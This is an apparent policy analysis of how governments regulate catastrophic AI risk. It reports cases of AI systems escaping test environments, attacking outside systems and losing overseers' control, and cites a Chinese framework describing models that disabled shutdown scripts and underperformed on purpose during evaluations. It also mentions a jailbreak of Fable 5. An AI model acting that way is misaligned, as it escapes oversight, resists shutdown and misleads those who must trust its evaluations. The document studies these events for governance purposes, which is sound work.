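On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large. Both laws are older and more general than SB 53, which that page does not cite. One likely reason for the omission is that SB 53's penalties are small and three of its four kinds of reportable incident require physical injury or a catastrophe.

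The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual safeguards removed, in an environment they could escape from. It says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI was assuring the public at the time that it ran such tests under strict control, that it broke its own internal policies, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

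No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the conduct. Although the suit responds to a past attack, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would be a precaution against a worse one. Lawsuits can therefore help prevent later harm, as regulation does, provided that the first accident is small.

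Private groups have asked for much more. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. They want the court to halt further development of the companies' models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, such as an agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library. No government considered here has ordered anything like the halt they want. Judges are usually wary of such broad orders, so the case is better evidence of how easily Americans can bring safety disputes to court than of what American law requires.

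California sued four months after the attack, while the European Commission was still preparing formal investigations in early December. The Commission's lawyers are also unsure whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from an internal test. California avoids that question because the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance have no exemption for research before release. But Bonta has to persuade a judge before OpenAI must change anything, whereas the Commission can issue an order itself if the Act applies.

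## How cautious is the US federal government in practice?

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Federal policy consists of presidential orders, agreements with companies and export controls under older laws, and it has changed direction twice since 2023.

### Reporting duties and their repeal

President Biden imposed the first federal duties on frontier developers in October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. His order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to report only on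 tests they had chosen to run, including any on bioweapons, hacking or a model's ability to copy itself.

In two ways the order reached further than today's state laws. For models trained mainly on biological data the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a thousand times lower, so it could cover small models that might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a maximum speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed a cluster would reach the main threshold in

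10<sup>26</sup> / 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, but the Commerce Department would still have known where the sites were, without depending on the developers to tell it.

The order did not give anyone the power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, as Mondaq notes. *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, an analysis from the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the order as the most substantial federal attempt to regulate AI, though one with limited impact.

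Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, criticized "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. CSIS points out that the plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, but gave few details. So the administration was still interested in testing, but developers no longer had to report anything.

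### The attempt to override state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order relies on a task force that challenges them in court and on limits to federal funding. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung notes that the order spared state rules on child safety and data centres. The order also set no deadline for the national framework that was supposed to replace the other state rules.

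The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law concerns consumer harm, so the outcome may reveal little about the laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own proposals. They would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted them.

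A bipartisan draft bill in June offered the states' supporters more in return for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. Illinois will require one audit a year, and only from 2028, so on this point the federal bill was stricter than any state law. Whether preemption reduces precaution depends on what replaces the state rules. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

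By late September Congress looked unlikely to pass anything on AI before the midterm elections except a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). In November the Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but face a presidential veto. He hopes this will produce a light federal law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

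As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides state laws on frontier AI. Trump can veto a strict federal bill, and congressional Democrats can block one that only removes state rules. The administration can still sue the states or withhold money from them.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Anthropic released it only to selected partners, according to The Information. This seems to have been the company's own decision, since the government did not ask any American developer to restrict a model before launch until June.

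The White House reacted quickly. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked about an order under which powerful models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". That would have put the burden of proof on developers, as the strongest version of the precautionary principle does.

In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* mentions evaluation but no power to block a release.

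Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump had worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

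He signed a weaker order on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests how well AI models can hack, using classified benchmarks, and decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days.
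3. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may itself come well before the public release. A participating developer might therefore give officials more time than headlines about a 30-day review implied. But participation is voluntary, and under the order, this section cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

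The benchmarks also cover only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen, but was poor at finding software flaws, would not meet the order's test. CAISI's agreements may fill some of this gap, since they concern national security more generally.

Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for what it still allowed companies to release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but thought it set up a substantial system for review. Events over the next ten days supported the firm's doubts about how voluntary the order was.

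### The order that took Fable offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted cybersecurity partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States and even if the person worked for Anthropic. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the letter as an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell a single company that one of its products now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

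Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the government's letter gave no specific reasons. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.

The source was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for other researchers to check. If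 it is right, the order reduced the danger very little, because an attacker could have switched to another model the same day.

The Commerce Department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

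The department attached conditions to lifting the controls. According to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its models and their safeguards. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

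### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI started with about 20 partners. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

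OpenAI presented this as cooperation, writing in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. But Tom's Hardware reports, citing unnamed sources, that Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him not to release the model without approval. Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously, because two weeks earlier Lutnick had signed the letter that shut down OpenAI's biggest rival.

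The White House cleared OpenAI's model after technical tests and talks with executives, and OpenAI scheduled the public release for 9 July (Holmberg 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The delay was about two weeks.

A week after that date, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series that the White House had just cleared. Judging by public accounts, officials had examined what customers might do with the model. The attack came from OpenAI's own testing, which the review did not control. A government can therefore delay a release and still miss a serious danger in the developer's internal testing.

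### An unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models around the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It then declined to publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would know the details.

Some details of the Trump administration's AI framework have leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. "National security" could include bioweapons, which would make the framework broader than the June order. The framework requires the government to keep covered models in high-security environments, restrict which employees can use them and log their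 use.

The framework excludes open models and disclaims any intention to restrict them after release. This is a large exemption for catastrophic risk, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Lutnick could have Fable 5 switched off within hours, but not an open model with the same abilities.

A coalition of 28 groups, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework in September. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the groups accept that some details may have to stay secret, but argue that the government should disclose the standards and structure. They warn that a process known only to the largest companies could entrench them and disadvantage smaller and open-source labs.

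It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since a published hacking benchmark would help developers train for the test and might show attackers what to look for. But this does not explain why the government also keeps secret which kinds of risk it tests for and what happens to a model that fails.

### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). At the launch, Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super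 intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

A government task force oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), and on 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must have hired an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, which is also the companies' deadline for board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

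The accord may still have some effect. If the auditors start work in early 2027, they will be about a year ahead of the first Illinois audits. A company that signed at the White House and then hired no auditor would also embarrass itself in front of an administration that has already shut down one competitor's product. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the accord does not require anyone to withhold a dangerous model. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, has not signed.

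### What each measure binds

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who can check | Known effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023 to January 2025) | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Commerce Department, from company reports | None |
| CAISI agreements | Nobody by statute; five companies agreed | CAISI | None, though CAISI tested Fable's safeguards |
| Export directive (June 2026) | Anthropic, by law | Commerce Department | Two models offline for over two weeks, then a new safeguard |
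| Request about GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Nobody, formally | White House offices | About two weeks' delay |
| Pre-release framework (August 2026) | Nobody; companies volunteer | NSA and other agencies, with unpublished standards | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Nobody; six companies signed | Auditors whom the companies hire | None so far |

The two measures that affected a release were improvised outside the framework that the administration designed for the purpose. OpenAI later submitted its Astra model to the voluntary review, and Altman told Axios, "But we of course did it." Officials have not disclosed whether that review changed anything.

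### Does security control count as precaution?

The case for calling Washington cautious rests on its actions in June, when it took one company's leading models off the market and held back another's. The European Commission gained comparable powers in August and has not yet blocked anything. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, on a report of a possible weakness, although nobody had shown that the model had harmed anyone. For 18 days the burden of proof was on Anthropic, which had to satisfy officials before it could restore access. The Next Web argues that secret benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview amount to a gate in practice, whatever the administration calls them.

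Sceptics can reply that the directive restricted only foreigners' access. Everyone lost Fable 5 because Anthropic's sign-up process could not verify nationality. If it had been able to, American users could have kept the model, including any who wanted to misuse it. An engineered pathogen would be just as deadly if an American made it, and a model could escape from a test without a foreign user. Export control makes most sense against a rival state, and Sobhan reports that the administration was worried about military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia.

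The sceptics are also right that the policy could easily disappear. Trump ended Biden's reporting duties in a day and dropped his own draft order a few hours before the ceremony. Lutnick can reimpose the controls on Anthropic, but a successor could just as easily abandon them. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders would struggle to notice if officials stopped applying it. California's law, by contrast, will bind developers until the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

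However, a government can be precautionary for reasons of national rivalry. The June directive was a drastic precaution against cyberattacks by foreigners, and probably a poor one if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things. The delay to GPT-5.6 is better evidence of caution because it applied to all users and came before the release.

Neither action has much to do with bioweapons or loss of control. For those risks the federal government has voluntary tests, a framework with undefined terms and an accord without penalties, and it requires less of developers than it did under Biden. Its caution is mostly about hacking, the danger that most directly affects its own networks, and even there it depends on officials deciding to intervene.

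In its statement protesting the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Such a law would openly give the government the same power over every developer that it used against one company in June. It would also go beyond anything the White House has proposed to Congress.

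## How cautious are China, Britain, South Korea and Japan?

Of these four countries, only China makes companies pass a government check, mainly for content the state considers unacceptable, before they offer a chatbot to the public. Britain has no specific requirements for frontier developers, but a large government body tests their models. South Korea has a statute with safety duties for very large models, but its conditions are so narrow that few or no models may meet them. Japan relies on voluntary cooperation.

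### What a Chinese chatbot has to pass

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, set the basic rules in its Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before launch. The provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

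The company first prepares documents about its training data, the rules its data labellers followed and its plan for monitoring the service. Then it tests the model against a national standard that lists 31 risks in five groups: unacceptable content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of individual rights and unreliable service. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to show that they meet the binding measures.

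Under an earlier version of these requirements, from February 2024, a company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. To stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything, the rules allow the model to refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless questions.

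None of the five groups covers help with biological weapons, skill at hacking or loss of control. The closest item, content that promotes terrorism in the first group, concerns the opinions a model expresses rather than the abilities it gives its user. A model could therefore pass every test and still give a novice real help in making a pathogen. The 2024 version told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware and biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues cite that passage as a precedent for adding tests for these risks now.

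### Loss of control in Chinese policy

China has issued several other measures relevant to advanced AI. Those with the most detail on catastrophic risk have the least legal force, as the table shows.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Content on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | None specific |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Guidance | AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models |
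| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Binding | A general call for AI risk assessment |
| Ethics-review guideline | April 2026 | Trial rules | Expert review of some autonomous systems |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidance | "Operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Loss of control, deception and autonomous cyberattacks |

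China's amended Cybersecurity Law explicitly refers to AI for the first time, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. The law's new article promises state support for AI development, along with ethical rules and better risk assessment. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, concludes in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the amendment creates no new binding duties for developers.

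The ethics-review guideline has more substance. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes how ten government departments told AI organisations to set up internal ethics committees. The departments themselves organise an expert review of high-risk work, which includes systems that influence public opinion or people's emotions, and systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is critical. A model that could help design a weapon would not obviously count as high-risk.

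The risk of losing control of AI first appeared in official Chinese guidance in September 2024, in the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework's drafters could not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later they added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. Nobody had yet seen an AI system break out of a test and attack another company, so the warning was precautionary by the definition used here. But it was only guidance and did not require anyone to act.

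The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. The framework now describes things models have already done, such as disabling the scripts meant to shut them down and performing worse on purpose when they notice an evaluation. It also describes a model that escaped its test environment to improve its score and broke into a real system outside. This closely matches the Hugging Face attack two months earlier, though the framework does not name OpenAI.

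The framework calls for AI to stay under human control at all times and for research on shared rules for catastrophic risks, but it also describes promoting innovation as the "first priority". Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in a television interview republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the framework to judge companies, even though it isn't compulsory. A company that expects an inspection therefore has some reason to follow it.

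China's guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is more practical. Under the May 2026 guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. A standards body has also published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

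In November 2026, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a voluntary pact on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, including stronger security against malicious attacks and faster deployment of agents in manufacturing and commerce.

#### How seriously do the leaders take it?

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, notes that the speech contains his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. But "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. The *Forum* finds it unclear whether China's leaders are worried about an AI system pursuing its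 own goals.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the same conference, is more sceptical. It reports that the authorities remain focused on information security and political content, and are unlikely to give much support to proposals about loss of control. Proposals to keep cyber, biological and chemical weapons from bad actors might get more support. A major state-affiliated think tank also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China.

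These assessments predate the third version of the framework, which is more specific than earlier versions. But *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". The documents are good evidence that Chinese officials have thought about loss of control, but much weaker evidence that they would hold back a Chinese company because of it.

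### Is China prepared for an AI catastrophe?

In February 2025 the Chinese government added AI security incidents to the dangers listed in its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities consider AI a possible cause of catastrophe, and ask whether China's rules match that concern.

Chinese law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases: preventing and preparing for them, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding and learning from what happened. The 2025 emergency guidelines apply these phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories with four levels of severity, and recommend automatically monitoring users' prompts and models' responses.

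Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparation for catastrophe is underdeveloped. Most existing measures address harmful content and ordinary security problems. No rule requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities, set capability limits in advance, or plan what to do when a model reaches those limits. They compare the missing measures to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes, which limit losses once a fire starts.

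They would fill the gap by adding two conditions to registration. A company would have to adopt a safety framework like those that California requires, and its model would have to pass tests for catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory already has a suitable set of evaluations, which goes with a framework it published with Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a release.

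Voluntary action has not closed the gap. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release. Three Chinese companies had also signed international commitments in Seoul that year, including one to publish a safety framework. By the end of 2025 none of the three had published one, although five other signatories had not either. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but did not release the findings.

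The paper covers rules and pledges, so it cannot show how well Chinese officials would handle an emergency. One small episode suggests they can move fast. After an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned firms and government agencies. They were mainly worried about data security, and the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete important data.

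The authors are also promoting a proposal. The essay *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, which makes the same case to a general audience, adds a diplomatic argument. It argues that American leaders are unlikely to believe China's speeches on safety while Chinese companies have worse safety practices than their American rivals, and that a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53 would be more convincing.

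China may still pass a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, included speeding up work on one in its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The council has been announcing plans for AI legislation since 2023.

### Does political control also reduce catastrophic risk?

China's registration system might reduce catastrophic risk even though the government built it for another purpose. The regulator already knows who offers chatbots to the public and has an established procedure for refusing registration. Adding a bioweapons test would mean changing a standard, whereas a country without registration would have to create the whole system first. Companies also take the binding rules seriously. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) describes how ByteDance and Alibaba disabled humanlike agents shortly before new rules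 on companion chatbots took effect.

Some existing safeguards may also help directly. A company that monitors conversations for forbidden political topics could use the same system to catch someone asking how to grow a pathogen.

But the registration rules apply only when a company offers a service to the Chinese public, so they do not cover a model that staff use only internally. They also do little about open-weight models, which are the main product of many Chinese labs. A company can register a well-filtered chatbot in China while anyone abroad downloads the underlying model and trains the filters out of it. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

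Political testing may also take the place of safety work. Asia Society found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. If so, they will work harder on the 31 listed risks than on others. People in the industry also blamed American limits on chip exports, which they said leave labs with less computing power for testing. That may be true, but they would benefit if those limits were lifted.

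Chinese developers seem to be becoming more careful about the risk that their models will be used for hacking. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reports that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. It is unclear whether regulators influenced either decision.

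However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese labs were tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks while some American labs slowed their releases. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as helpful to defenders, and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. This argument has some merit. Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model to analyse the July attack because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

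The Chinese state could intervene if it wanted to. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that in 2026 it blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. Beijing was protecting an industry it considers strategic. Like Washington's action against Anthropic, the case shows that a government has strong powers over AI companies, but not that it would use them to prevent bioweapons or loss of control.

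Political control reduces catastrophic risk a little, through monitoring and a regulator that could act quickly. The much larger benefit is still hypothetical, because officials would have to decide to test for different things.

### Britain has testers without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park AI summit. The government renamed it in February 2025 to stress national security and crime. By then it was the largest body of its kind. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The comparable unit at the EU's AI Office had 36 people in August 2026.

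The institute tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, hack into computer systems or act autonomously in dangerous ways. It also tries to defeat their safeguards. This work is much more relevant to catastrophic risk than anything in the Chinese registration tests.

Developers give the institute access by agreement, as they do with CAISI in the United States. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading labs had not let the institute test models before release, months after promising at Bletchley to cooperate. In late 2024 the institute and CAISI published joint tests they had run on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

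In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that some safeguards were improving quickly. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a general method for extracting dangerous biological information from one model, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A determined expert could still succeed, but that much skilled work would deter many other people.

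The testing sometimes changes a product. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that the company had made improvements as a result. This is better evidence of practical caution than many statutes are, although it comes from OpenAI itself.

The institute can also test an open-weight model after release without anyone's permission. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment the institute had set up. The Straits Times took this as a sign that Chinese models could evade restrictions just as American ones had. The incident also shows that testing dangerous models is itself risky.

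However, the institute cannot demand a model or a document, delay a release or fine anyone. If a developer refuses access or ignores a warning, the institute can complain in public or in private. A developer that expects criticism has a reason to refuse access.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to change this with binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative plans, mentioned such requirements without naming a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government then postponed the bill, partly so that it could also cover copyright. As of December 2026, Britain has no such law.

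### South Korea regulates models that may not exist

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns transparency and AI in sensitive areas such as health care, but Article 32 sets safety duties for developers of very large models. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life cycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

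These duties are similar in kind to the EU's, and they could cover a model before release because they apply throughout its life cycle. The main difference is who has to comply. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same as in the American state laws and ten times the EU's. To be covered, a model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk with a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Korean press reports at the time said the ministry did not think any existing model, Korean or foreign, met all the conditions.

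The number of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has grown since, so the duties may come to matter, perhaps most for American companies, whose largest models are much larger than those of Korean developers. The conditions about technology and risk also let the ministry decide that a particular model does not count. Public sources do not show whether it has applied Article 32 to anyone.

If a developer breaks the rules, the ministry can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of New York's maximum penalty for a first offence. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so none is likely before late January 2027.

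The act exempts AI that the government uses only for defence or national security. It does not define a catastrophe or list particular dangers, so a developer could in theory meet the duty to assess risks with a report that includes little about weapons.

### Japan's law is meant to promote AI

Japan's parliament passed its first general AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Most of the text promotes the research, development and use of AI, as the full title indicates. The law creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan.

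Companies have a duty to try to cooperate with the government's measures. If AI harms people's rights, the government can look into the case and offer guidance and advice. The law does not impose fines, let the government stop a release, or set separate duties for frontier models.

The more relevant commitments are voluntary. When Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, it led work on an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. The code asks them to look for risks from biological and other weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. Japan also founded an AI safety institute in 2024, but it is much smaller than Britain's and mainly writes guidance on testing.

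Japan's approach may work reasonably well for Japanese companies, which have strong reasons to stay on good terms with ministries. But the companies most likely to build a catastrophically dangerous model are American or Chinese, and informal pressure from Tokyo presumably affects them less.

### Testing capacity and legal power

Suppose a company finishes a model without realising that it could help novices make a pathogen. Britain's AI Security Institute would have a good chance of noticing if the company gave it access, but the company would decide what to do next. In China, the model could pass its registration tests because none of the questions would reveal the danger. If Chinese officials learned of the danger some other way, they could probably block the service within days.

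In South Korea, a developer above the threshold would have to do its own risk assessment, which might miss the problem. The ministry could order a correction once someone found it. In Japan, nobody would have to look for the problem, and the government could only give advice.

The table below applies the scorecard for catastrophic AI harm to all four countries. "Low" means close to the less precautionary answer and "high" means close to the more precautionary one.

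| Question | China | Britain | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the government act? | Medium: before public launch | Medium: tests before some releases, by agreement | High: duties throughout the life cycle | Low: guidance only |
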